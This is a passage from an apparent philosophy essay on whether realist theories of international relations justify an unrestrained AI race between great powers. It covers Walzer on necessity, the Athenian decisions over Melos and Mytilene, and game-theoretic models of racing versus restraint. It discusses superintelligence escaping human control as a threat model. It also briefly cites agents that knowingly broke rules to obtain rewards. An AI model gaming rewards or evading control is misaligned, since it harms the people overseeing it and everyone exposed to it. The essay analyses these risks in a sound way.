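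AI might remove that limit. Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* applies the theory to AI and global hegemony. He describes the hope that superintelligence will cure terminal diseases and end war and injustice, and quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that it should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. He also thinks states will very likely use AI for war.

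On Mearsheimer's assumptions, a great power would hesitate to rely on Bostrom's principle because it cannot be sure that its rival is building superintelligence for everyone's benefit, or that the rival's next leader will want to. A system that can design medicines may also be able to plan a war. Building superintelligence first then seems safest, especially if the winner could dominate the world. But Tinnirello also mentions the risk that a superintelligence might decide it has no use for humans. If that risk is high, a state that cares most about survival has a self-interested reason not to hurry.

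The essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* draws a calmer conclusion from the same theory. It imagines a Hegemon and a Challenger that are both trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Following Mearsheimer, it assumes that both countries want to maximise their relative power, but it concludes that AGI would not make conflict much more likely if it did what its makers intended. So even someone who accepts offensive realism has to argue separately about how AI will affect relations between great powers.

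### Inevitable or indispensable

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, answers the Athenian envoys at Melos by distinguishing two meanings of "necessary". An event is inevitable if it will happen whatever anyone decides. An act is indispensable if some aim cannot be achieved without it, but people can still ask whether the aim is worth it. The envoys mixed the two meanings and relied mostly on inevitability. If they were right, Walzer says, criticising Athens would make as little sense as criticising a stone for falling.

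He then asks the reader to imagine the Athenian assembly that adopted the policy. A speaker there could hardly tell the citizens that the conquest was inevitable, because they were about to decide whether to attempt it. The speaker could argue only that it was indispensable for preserving the empire.

Walzer finds two weaknesses in that argument. First, it assumes that Athens's empire was worth preserving, which some Athenians doubted, and that the empire had to be a uniform system of domination, which more doubted. Second, it treats the fall of Athens as certain if Melos were spared, when the generals could say only that the risk of revolt would be higher. Their opponents could ask whether a massacre would lower that risk, what harm it would do, and whether another policy would work as well.

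Athens already had experience of leaving Melos independent. According to a passage of Thucydides annotated by Agathon Associates (2007), the general Nicias took 60 ships and 2,000 heavy infantry to Melos in 426 BC, ravaged the land, failed to make the islanders submit and sailed away. Melos stayed independent for the next ten years, and Athens still had an empire in 416. The danger may have grown by then, but anyone who said so in the assembly would have needed evidence, and another citizen could have disputed it.

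Walzer adds that people can judge an outcome inevitable only after the event. Thucydides thought that the growth of Athenian power, and the fear it caused in Sparta, were the underlying cause of the Peloponnesian War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Graham Allison with popularising the phrase "Thucydides trap" for the danger created when a rising power rivals an established one, and writers now often apply it to China and the United States. But Thucydides was writing about a war that had already happened, while an official who calls an unlimited AI race inevitable is talking about decisions that he and his colleagues have yet to make.

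### The decree that Athens reversed

No account of the debate over Melos survives, although Plutarch names the politician Alcibiades as a leading supporter of the massacre. Walzer uses an earlier case to show that the assembly had a real choice. The city of Mytilene, an Athenian ally, rebelled in 428 BC. After Athens recaptured it, the assembly voted to kill all the adult men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. The next day, many citizens felt the decree was cruel, and the assembly met again.

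In Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Cleon, the decree's most prominent defender, argues that the whole city is guilty and deserves its punishment. His opponent Diodotus tells the assembly to give pity no more weight than Cleon would, and argues that Athens would gain more by trying only the men whom its general, Paches, had sent back as guilty and leaving the rest alone.

Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands. A second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first. Its crew ate at their oars and slept in turns, and they reached Mytilene just after Paches had read the original order, as he was preparing to carry it out. If a few more citizens had voted with Cleon, historians might now explain a massacre at Mytilene as something an empire at war had to do.

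Even so, the Athenians were not especially merciful. On Cleon's motion they executed more than a thousand prisoners as leaders of the revolt, and they also pulled down the city's walls and took its ships. A realist could say that the Athenians simply calculated their interests twice and did it better the second time. Walzer replies that moral anxiety made them reopen the question. That fits Thucydides' account, although we cannot tell from the vote how many citizens changed their minds out of remorse. In any case, a realist who explains the reversal this way gives up the claim of inevitability, because an assembly that can calculate again and reverse its decision has a choice.

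The Mytilene vote is only indirect evidence about Melos. Athenian voters rejected a massacre that a powerful speaker had called for, and Walzer infers that they could have done so again, but this does not show that sparing Melos would have been safe. A defender of the attack could still argue that it would have been unsafe, though he would then have to claim that the attack was indispensable.

### "If we do not build it, they will"

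Supporters of an AI race often say that if their own country does not build some powerful system, its rival will. Karp and Zamiska say a version of this when they predict that America's adversaries will build AI weapons without stopping to debate them. People who say this usually want their listeners to accept three claims, each of which needs its own defence: that the rival will build the system, that racing is indispensable, and that nobody is to blame.

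RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the United States and China to intensify as AGI comes closer, and that forecast may well be right. But it concerns two countries that are already competing. The "if we do not build it" argument depends on what China would do if the United States held back, and China's behaviour while the United States races is weak evidence about that. The answer also depends on the technology. China might build a better coding model whatever Washington did, but build a fully autonomous weapon only in response to an American one. Or American restraint might delay the Chinese weapon by five years, which would leave time for an agreement or for better tests.

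If both governments believe that a race is unavoidable, their belief can cause one. Suppose each government values both holding back at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. Let *p* be the chance it assigns to its rival racing. Then holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, while racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, which equals 3 − *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is below one third. If each government thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to race, both will race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. If each puts the chance at 20 per cent, both will hold back. Only their expectations change between the two cases. An official who keeps announcing that the race is unavoidable may therefore help to bring it about by leading the rival to expect it.

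If racing alone is worth 5 instead, racing is better whatever the rival does, so reassurance won't help. Mearsheimer's great powers are in roughly this position, because they prefer dominance to a stable balance, while Waltz's more cautious states are closer to the original example. Which case fits AI depends on whether Washington and Beijing would each rather have a lone lead than mutual restraint. Anarchy alone doesn't determine that preference, which also depends on what their leaders want and how dangerous they think a lone lead would be.

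Even if the rival is certain to build the system, that does not show that racing is necessary. Anyone who claims it is must say what it is necessary for. Ensuring a country's survival is a different aim from keeping its companies ahead, just as saving Athens was a different aim from saving its empire. Whether a country's survival depends on winning the AI race is a question of fact.

Realists also have to show that the particular measure critics object to is necessary. Even if the United States needs models as capable as China's, it could still test them properly before giving them control of weapons, and it could refuse to field a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Hegseth gave Pentagon officials a reason to choose speed when he told them that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment. They could have chosen otherwise, so it is fair to ask whether the reason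 was good enough.

A government that builds a dangerous system is responsible for building it, even if its rival would have done the same, so it is wrong to conclude that nobody is to blame. Suppose a pharmacist sells poison to a man who has told her that he plans to kill his wife. She says in her defence that the shop across the road would have sold it to him anyway. If so, refusing might not have saved the wife, but the pharmacist still helped him. If her defence excused one government, it would also excuse its rival, and nobody would be responsible for a race that either of them might have slowed.

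A government has a better defence if its rival would do more harm with the system than it would. The pharmacist cannot say this, because the man would have used the other shop's poison in the same way. Aschenbrenner defends American leadership on these grounds, since he thinks a dictatorship's superintelligence would be much worse than a democracy's. But a government that argues this way admits that it could have held back and claims that it was right not to, so it is offering a justification, not the excuse that it had no choice. Anyone who offers this justification has to show that the rival's victory would be worse, that racing makes that victory less likely, and that the race itself will not cause a greater disaster.

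### The realist answer to Walzer

Many realists would say that Walzer has refuted a view they never held. Hendrickson (1997), in *In Defense of Realism*, complains that Walzer treats realism as a kind of "moral atheism", which few realists profess. He writes that the argument from necessity is "not to be taken literally". A leader faces what Hendrickson calls a "moral necessity" to do whatever preserves the state's independence and survival. It seems necessary only because the leader has already decided that independence and survival come first.

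People often say they have to do something when they could do otherwise. A father who says he has to leave a meeting because his daughter is in hospital could stay. He means that his daughter matters more than the meeting. Most people would agree with him, but they might not if he said he had to leave for a football match.

Hendrickson limits the permission to extreme cases, when the safety of the state is in question, and points out that moral and legal restraints are therefore obligatory at other times. His view is a version of the priority thesis. He finds the same idea in Thomas Jefferson, who held that saving one's country is a higher duty than obeying its written laws. Jefferson's example was George Washington, who levelled the suburbs of Yorktown while besieging the town. The eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel took a narrower view of what necessity permits. He allowed a state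 to do whatever it needed to preserve itself, provided the means were not unjust in themselves. On Vattel's view, some ways of winning an AI race would be wrong even if the state could not survive without them.

Walzer is closer to Hendrickson here than his chapter against realism might suggest. He accepts, with evident reluctance, that leaders may override the rights of innocent people when the danger is extreme, an exception he calls "supreme emergency". Hendrickson considers this the old doctrine of necessity under another name, but credits Walzer with seriously trying to keep it narrow.

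By giving up the literal claim, Hendrickson concedes that a moral choice has been made. Others can then ask why the state's independence should outweigh the lives of foreigners, and whether that independence is really in danger. But he still thinks that if the choice is sound and the danger is real, leaders may, and should, do things that would otherwise be wrong. Critics must also judge them by the circumstances they faced, without hindsight. Walzer's point about uncertainty supports this, because an official who has to decide about an AI programme before anyone knows how capable it will be may make a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

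Hendrickson acknowledges that governments can easily abuse the doctrine. He says the abuses are built into it, because it is unclear what a state is preserving when it preserves itself, and because states in an insecure world tend to treat every loss of security as a threat to survival. In AI, an official might argue that losing chip sales would shrink the domestic industry, which would lead to weaker models, then a weaker army, and finally conquest. Each step sounds plausible, but if each has only a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that lost sales would lead to conquest is about 6 per cent. That risk may justify some precautions, but it is far from a present threat to survival.

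An emergency can also last for decades. Hendrickson describes necessity as an almost permanent condition from the Second World War until around 1990, because the great powers relied on nuclear threats to deter one another. If an AI race lasted as long and governments treated all of it as an emergency, the restraints he considers obligatory in normal times would hardly ever apply. A realist who wants to keep the exception narrow therefore needs a way to tell when the emergency has ended.

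### Can a theory of behaviour give permission?

Hendrickson's argument starts from a value, the independence of the state. Structural realism contains no such value, so by itself it cannot show that any act is permissible. It might still excuse states if it showed that they cannot restrain themselves, but neither Waltz nor Mearsheimer claims this. Waltz says that structure pushes states in certain directions without determining what each will do, and Mearsheimer admits that great powers sometimes act against his theory and usually suffer for it. If they are right, restraint is possible, though usually harmful to the state that shows it. Lecture notes on Waltz from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that his critics share a similar view, that more is socially and politically possible than his theory allows.

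A structural realist might answer that individual freedom makes little difference in the long run, because leaders who choose restraint lose power or their countries fall behind, and more competitive leaders or countries take their place. This is the best argument for structural compulsion, and it works well for a market with hundreds of small firms, where one firm's restraint has almost no effect on the others. It works less well for an AI race with two leading powers, because if Washington slows down, Beijing faces a different situation. Great powers also seldom disappear as quickly as bankrupt firms, so a restrained government has some time to see how its rival responds.

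Structural realism is still relevant to moral criticism. If restraint usually does states serious harm, a critic who demands it has to take that harm into account, and may have to accept that a government can do less for outsiders than she would like. Mearsheimer goes further and says that states should follow his theory because that is the best way to survive. But this "should" is advice about how to achieve an aim, and such advice does not make an action morally permissible. Similarly, a doctor's diagnosis that a patient will die without a new kidney does not give him permission to take his neighbour's.

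## Survival: does it depend on winning the AI race?

Realists who appeal to necessity usually mean that a great power has to win the AI race to survive. Hendrickson's version of the priority thesis depends on this claim, because he permits leaders to do what would otherwise be wrong only when the state's independence or survival is in danger. If a state could lose the race and still survive, this exception would not apply. If racing were more dangerous than holding back, even a government that cared only about survival would have reason to hold back.

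### How an AI lead could defeat a nuclear power

As long as two states can destroy each other's cities, neither can safely conquer the other. The winner of an AI race could therefore threaten a nuclear-armed rival's survival only if it could stop the rival from retaliating. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might wreck power grids by cyberattack or win battles with better drones, but its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent that retaliation too. Its AI might locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or design a missile defence that nothing could get through.

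A small lead could grow into a large one if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a state running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, they would do a decade's work in a year. A rival that started the same process six months later would start five years behind, measured at the earlier pace of research. It might never catch up, so a government could reasonably worry about falling even slightly behind.

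In the RAND collection on the AGI race, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that any such lead would defeat a nuclear deterrent. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and because the attacker could never rehearse the operation, even a brilliant AI would have no test data to estimate the odds from. The defender could also add decoys or move its forces at random. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port, and Fearon points out that drug smugglers get through despite great efforts to stop them. His main example is North Korea, which has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons.

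Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory that its opponent does not consider vital, and that China might use better targeting in an attack on Taiwan. His argument gives states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally little reason to feel secure. But if he is right, the United States or China could lose the AI race and still keep its independence.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that people who guess whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The analogy is a good reason not to rule out disarmament, but it doesn't show that disarmament is likely. Fearon anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that people can't compare policies sensibly if they may credit AI with any power that physics allows. An attacker would also need to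 be nearly certain of success, since one surviving submarine could destroy several cities, and those who say that AI would provide such certainty have not shown how. Still, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a government might attack a rival's AI programme because it feared a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

### What has to survive?

"Survival" can refer to a country's population, its independence, its regime or its primacy, meaning its position as the strongest state. A country can lose some of these without losing the others. After its defeat in 1945, Japan lost its wartime regime for good and its independence for almost seven years, but most of its people lived. Britain lost its primacy in the twentieth century and kept the other three.

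If AI escaped human control and turned out to be as dangerous as many researchers fear, it could kill everyone. The scholar Nathan Sears argues that a threat to humanity is also a threat to national survival. A rival with a decisive advantage would threaten a state's independence and regime, and might kill many of its people. A rival that had only better models and faster growth would threaten only the state's primacy, which Hendrickson's permission would not cover.

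A state that won the race could still lose its regime. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the few officials or company staff who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too, which would make a coup much easier. If the United States raced to protect its democracy from China, it might lose that democracy to a coup at home.

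People rank these kinds of survival differently. When scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues report that he set the acceptable risk at three in a million. They contrast his view with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that the attitude behind the slogan could lead officials to accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI.

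Whether Washington should build superintelligence can depend on how it ranks a Chinese victory against loss of control. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, building it carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, while holding back leaves a 20 per cent chance that Beijing will build it. Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But suppose that Washington cares mainly about keeping Americans alive, and that a Chinese project would also have a 10 per cent risk of escaping control. Holding back then carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction, against 10 per cent for building, so Washington should hold back unless it expects a victorious China to kill Americans on a huge scale.

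### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, only to show which judgements matter. Two equally strong states each decide whether to race or hold back. Each values winning at 1, parity at 0.6, a rival's win at 0.2 and loss of control at 0. The risk of losing control is *q* if one side races, *p* if both do, and zero if neither does.

- If both hold back, each gets 0.6.
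- If one races alone, it gets 1 − *q* on average, and the other gets 0.2(1 − *q*).
- If both race and keep control, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. With the risk included, mutual racing is worth 0.6(1 − *p*).

| Risks | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.1, *p* = 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| *q* = 0.5, *p* = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
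| *q* = 0.5, *p* = 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

With the low risks in the top row, racing gives a state a better result whatever its rival does: 0.9 rather than 0.6 if the rival holds back, and 0.48 rather than 0.18 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states race and get 0.48 although both would have preferred the 0.6 they would get if both held back.

The middle row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. As in the earlier example with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a state does best to copy its rival. With the middle row's numbers, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below about 42 per cent.

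In the bottom row, holding back is best even if the rival races. A state that holds back is in a bad position, worth only 0.1, but if it raced too, both states would almost certainly lose control.

Racing alone is better for a government than mutual restraint whenever *q* is below 0.4. If its rival races, abstaining is better than joining only if joining would cut the chance of keeping control by more than two-thirds. That is a large reduction, so a government that is sure its rival will race will usually want to race too.

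### How dangerous must racing be?

The 0.4 threshold depends on how bad loss of control is. In the illustration, winning is 0.4 better than parity and loss of control is 0.6 worse, so loss of control is only one and a half times as bad as winning is good. Many people would consider extinction far worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general rule. If loss of control is *k* times as bad as winning is good, compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, then racing against a restrained rival is worse than also showing restraint once the risk of losing control exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 50 per cent if *k* is 1, 10 per cent if *k* is 9, and 1 per cent if *k* is 99.

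A state whose rival holds back is in no danger of losing, so this rule does not include how bad a rival's victory would be. How bad it would be matters when the rival might cheat. If a rival's win were worth 0 instead of 0.2 in the stag hunt, each state would hold back only while it thought the other was less than 33 per cent likely to race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025) reach a similar result with a model in which two identical countries choose between normal and accelerated development. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI and that acceleration makes AGI riskier. Cooperation becomes stable once both countries think the costs are greater than the advantage of being first, although both may still accelerate. Root (*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026) likewise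 finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each race or pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and catastrophe −*C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, which equals 1 if the winner takes everything. The higher the technological uncertainty, *σ*, the less a lead in capability determines who wins.

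Let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both states choose the same policy. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*))*L* − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1)*L* − 1.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1), these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 each pauses regardless. The thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 if *W* falls to 0.7, or to about 0.8 and 2.2 if uncertainty doubles instead. Restraint is therefore easier when losing is less disastrous and when neither side can be confident of winning.

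A large lead can make agreement harder. If one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both are equally cautious, it will pause regardless of what its rival does once *C* reaches about 1.4. The weaker state will not pause in return until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call the situation between these two values "Subversion". It counts against the hope that a comfortable American lead would persuade China to slow down.

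The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Median estimates for extinction are often nearer 5 per cent. When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still wins safely, so the pause resembles slow, careful development more than a halt. The model is therefore weaker evidence for a moratorium.

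Roussel and colleagues add that leaders act on the harm they perceive, and argue that this perceived harm is rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, that year's international summit at Bletchley Park, and President Biden's executive order requiring developers to share safety test results. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so growing alarm among experts and voters does not reliably change government policy.

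Restraint can also be the better choice when the danger is small, provided that little depends on winning. Suppose Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, so that in the illustration winning is worth only 0.65 and a rival's win 0.55. With the low risks from the top row of the table, racing alone is worth 0.585, abstaining alone 0.495 and mutual racing 0.48. A state then does better by holding back, whether or not its rival races. So a realist who agrees with Fearon can favour restraint without believing that loss of control is likely.

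### Can racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, accept the racers' main premise. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their own survival first, but argue that a race would be self-defeating under these assumptions.

If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, Beijing has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the American project before it is finished. Washington could race without much risk of war only if Beijing did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it could win. If Beijing did not understand the stakes, Washington would have no reason to race. Hiding the project's progress would be very hard because its data centres would be very hard to hide. If Beijing thought it could win, the race would be close, leaving no time for safety work.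 This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because a lead long enough for careful safety work might also be long enough to frighten China into attacking.

The same premise implies that losing control of AI would be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. AI would probably have to improve very suddenly to give one state a decisive advantage, since otherwise rivals would have time to catch up, steal the technology or intervene. But sudden improvement would leave engineers the least time to learn how to control the system.

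From these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its restrained rival 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival is 85 per cent likely to race, which helps explain why they think inspections would not need to be close to perfect. But they chose the numbers to describe a trust dilemma, not on the basis of evidence. They argue more convincingly that racing is dangerous than that cooperation would be easy.

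Rendall and colleagues also warn that a country might lose control of AI or lose the race it started. They are less sure that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and it is hard to imagine anyone bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a race would make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

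They also question whether China is racing to superintelligence, since they find little in its public statements or conduct to suggest it. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. If China is not yet racing, the United States could prompt it to start by racing itself, and so create the threat it meant to prevent.

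Fearon says he has no considered view on how likely loss of control is, and is wary of arguments about a superintelligence that nobody can yet describe. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. As evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain rewards, they cite investigations in August 2026 into a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. Such incidents make the worry more credible, but they involved systems much weaker than superintelligence, and experts still disagree about whether developers would detect and correct the problem in time.

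A realist who puts the risk of losing control at 5 per cent can say the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as long as losing control is less than 19 times as bad as winning is good. Someone who accepts the same 5 per cent but thinks human extinction is far worse than that will conclude that it isn't one.

### What if the rival races anyway?

Restraint is harder once a race has started. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, which would hurt both if it went wrong, whoever deployed it. Because the loss from a catastrophe appears in both players' payoffs, it cancels out when each compares deploying with waiting. Each then deploys early for fear of being second, even when the expected payoff is negative. Tan calls the situations where this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the possible catastrophe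 gets worse, because the players become no more cautious even though deploying is a bad bet in more situations. A shorter Lowy Institute article on the suicide region attributes this behavior to states seeing certain defeat as worse than a high risk of shared ruin.

In the illustration, this is the case where the rival is certain to race and the risk stays the same if the other state joins in, so *p* equals *q*. Joining is then worth 0.6(1 − *q*) and abstaining 0.2(1 − *q*), so joining is three times as good however large the risk is. If the risk is 90 per cent, joining is worth 0.06 and abstaining 0.02.

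According to Tan, Abraham and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they model a choice made before the race begins. That is a fair point, but it means that much depends on whether the rival can still be persuaded to stop. A second competitor may also make both sides hurry, and Tan accepts that faster deployment is more dangerous. If so, joining adds some risk that abstaining would avoid. That added risk would still have to be very large to make abstaining the better choice, so the argument for joining is strong once the rival can no longer be persuaded to stop.

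Tan proposes, among other remedies, sharing the benefits of winning so that coming second is less disastrous. Two governments could promise this in a treaty, but a winner with a decisive advantage could break the promise, and nobody could then enforce it.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep even a mutual moratorium, because armed forces want some of the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking. A moratorium, like the training cap, would also mean little without verification. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, add that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see much that governments want to hide. Katzke and Futerman use earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe to argue that superintelligence is an exception, because building it would require unusually large data centres and no economy would yet depend on it. They concede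 that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to eventually improve enough for developers to use widely available hardware. A verified agreement might therefore work for some years, but not permanently.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that cannot trust its rival to hold back may still be able to deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers already face Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for strategic monopoly, others will disable its project to protect themselves. They might start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its cooling or power systems, and finally bomb its data centres. This argument does not settle whether such attacks would be morally permissible.

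In the top row of the table, a state that raced alone could expect 0.9, more than the 0.6 from mutual restraint. Suppose that its rival has a chance *m* of disabling the project, which would leave the racer at 0.4, with wrecked data centres and a diplomatic crisis. Racing alone is now worth 0.9(1 − *m*) + 0.4*m*, or 0.9 − 0.5*m*, which is less than 0.6 if *m* is above 60 per cent. A credible threat can therefore make restraint worthwhile even for a government that thinks it could keep its AI under control.

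Sabotage would work only if the rival noticed the project in time and knew which data centres mattered, and if the racer accepted the loss without starting a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want governments to agree on the steps of escalation, put data centres far from cities and permit inspections, which suggests that the threat of sabotage would not keep the peace on its own.

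Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Their proposals include making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI weapons. If Fearon is right, protecting submarines and isolating nuclear command systems from outside networks would do more for American survival than a few months' lead in AI.

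### The same policy for different reasons

If racing threatens a state's survival more than restraint does, a realist can support a verified limit on AI without conceding that morality binds states. Self-interest can even justify helping a rival. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants another to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder for unauthorised people to use nuclear weapons.

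Realists and moral critics agree only while the danger to the racing state is large enough. In the illustration, a self-interested state whose rival holds back will race whenever *q* is below 0.4. But the two states' payoffs total 1.2 if both hold back and 1.2(1 − *q*) if one races, so someone who counted both countries equally would prefer restraint at any risk above zero. Tan similarly argues that a player who takes full account of its own ruin still ignores the other player's and so deploys too early. The people of more than 190 other countries would also bear the risk, and none of these models includes them.

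The two sides also disagree when racing is safe for the racer but ruinous for others. Suppose a government can gain a year on its rival by releasing an untested AI system that manages electricity grids. If the system fails, the government's engineers can run the domestic grid by hand, but poorer countries that buy the system cannot do the same, and their hospitals would lose power for weeks. The release does not threaten the government's survival, so a realist who exempts states from morality would object only if it damaged the country's interests in some other way. A moral critic would object because it endangers hospital patients abroad.

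Finally, suppose that engineers learn to control superintelligence reliably. Then *q* falls to almost zero, and racing alone is worth nearly 1, compared with 0.6 for restraint. The critic can still object that the winner would dominate everyone else, but the realist has lost the main reason for holding back. A treaty that two governments kept only because they feared losing control would be most likely to collapse when one of them believed it had solved that problem.

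## National interest: must a government put its own state first?

When a government could race to develop AI without endangering itself but would endanger people abroad, it has to decide how much those people count. Many realists answer that its first duty is to its own state. They accept that officials have duties, but say that officials act for their citizens and may not put those citizens at risk to satisfy the officials' own scruples.

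### The government as agent

In *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985), the American diplomat George Kennan replies to readers who thought he had advocated an amoral foreign policy. He writes that a government is "an agent, not a principal", acting for its society as a lawyer acts for a client. Its main obligation is therefore to that society's interests, whatever moral impulses some members may feel. Kennan lists three such interests: military security, the integrity of the country's political life and the well-being of its people. He says these interests "have no moral quality" and that a government needs no moral justification for pursuing them.

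Beitz quotes an earlier book by Kennan, *Realities of American Foreign Policy*, which accepts morality in a government's methods but rejects it as a general standard for how states behave. Kennan warns that American values may not suit people everywhere, and that the purposes of states, unlike their methods, may not be open to moral judgment. Beitz argues that Kennan's conclusion does not follow, because a moral principle can be sound even if some people reject it.

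Morgenthau (1978) makes a similar argument based on sacrifice in *Politics Among Nations*. He argues that a person may insist on justice even if the world perishes, but a state has no right to do so on behalf of the people in its care. He adds that a state may not let its disapproval of attacks on liberty get in the way of successful action "inspired by the moral principle of national survival".

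Morgenthau is writing here about disapproval of what others do. Churchill loathed Stalin's government but allied with it in 1941, and few people think he should have refused. Similarly, Washington might sell AI chips to a monarchy that jails its critics, because the monarchy would otherwise buy Chinese ones. In both cases someone else commits the wrong, so realists need a further argument to show that a government may commit wrongs itself.

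Kennan is sceptical of American protests about other governments' behaviour, but says that moral principle has a place in America's own conduct. After the Second World War he supported creating facilities for secret operations, but by 1985 he regretted it, because such operations conflicted with American standards and compromised the country's diplomacy. He still allowed for rare exceptions.

### A moral argument for setting moral limits aside

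Someone who wants to use the agency argument to defend an unrestrained AI race has to extend it roughly as follows:

1. A government is the agent of its people.
2. An agent must serve its principal's interests, even when its own conscience would prefer something else.
3. The survival of the state is one of the people's most important interests.
4. Therefore a government must set aside any moral limit that conflicts with the national interest.

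The argument that a government must put its own state first is a moral one, because it is about what officials owe to other people. Officials can have a duty to protect security even if, as Kennan remarked, security itself has no moral quality. A patient's thirst has no moral quality either, but a nurse who ignores it does wrong. The argument can therefore support the priority thesis, which holds that the state's survival outranks its duties to outsiders, but not the exemption thesis. Anyone who says that states have no duties to outsiders still needs to explain why they have duties to their own citizens.

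According to Beitz, Morgenthau could mean either that moral standards do not apply to foreign policy or that states are morally justified in following the national interest. Beitz thinks Morgenthau probably meant the second, but still classes the view as scepticism. He argues that a principle that could never require a state to act against its own interests is no more a morality than a rule that each person should always look after himself.

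That seems slightly unfair to Morgenthau, who also says that states must judge their actions by universal moral principles. The duty he describes can also demand sacrifices from officials. A president may have to give up a cause she cares about, or her career, to protect the country. But Beitz objects that if the national interest always comes first, the nation itself never has to give up anything for outsiders.

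### Reason of state

The older doctrine of reason of state permits a ruler to break ordinary moral rules for the good of the state. Some of its defenders valued the state for more than what it does for its citizens. In the *Philosophy of Right*, the German philosopher Hegel calls the state "the actuality of the ethical Idea" and holds that individuals find their real freedom in it. He also holds that a state's own welfare is its highest law in dealing with other states.

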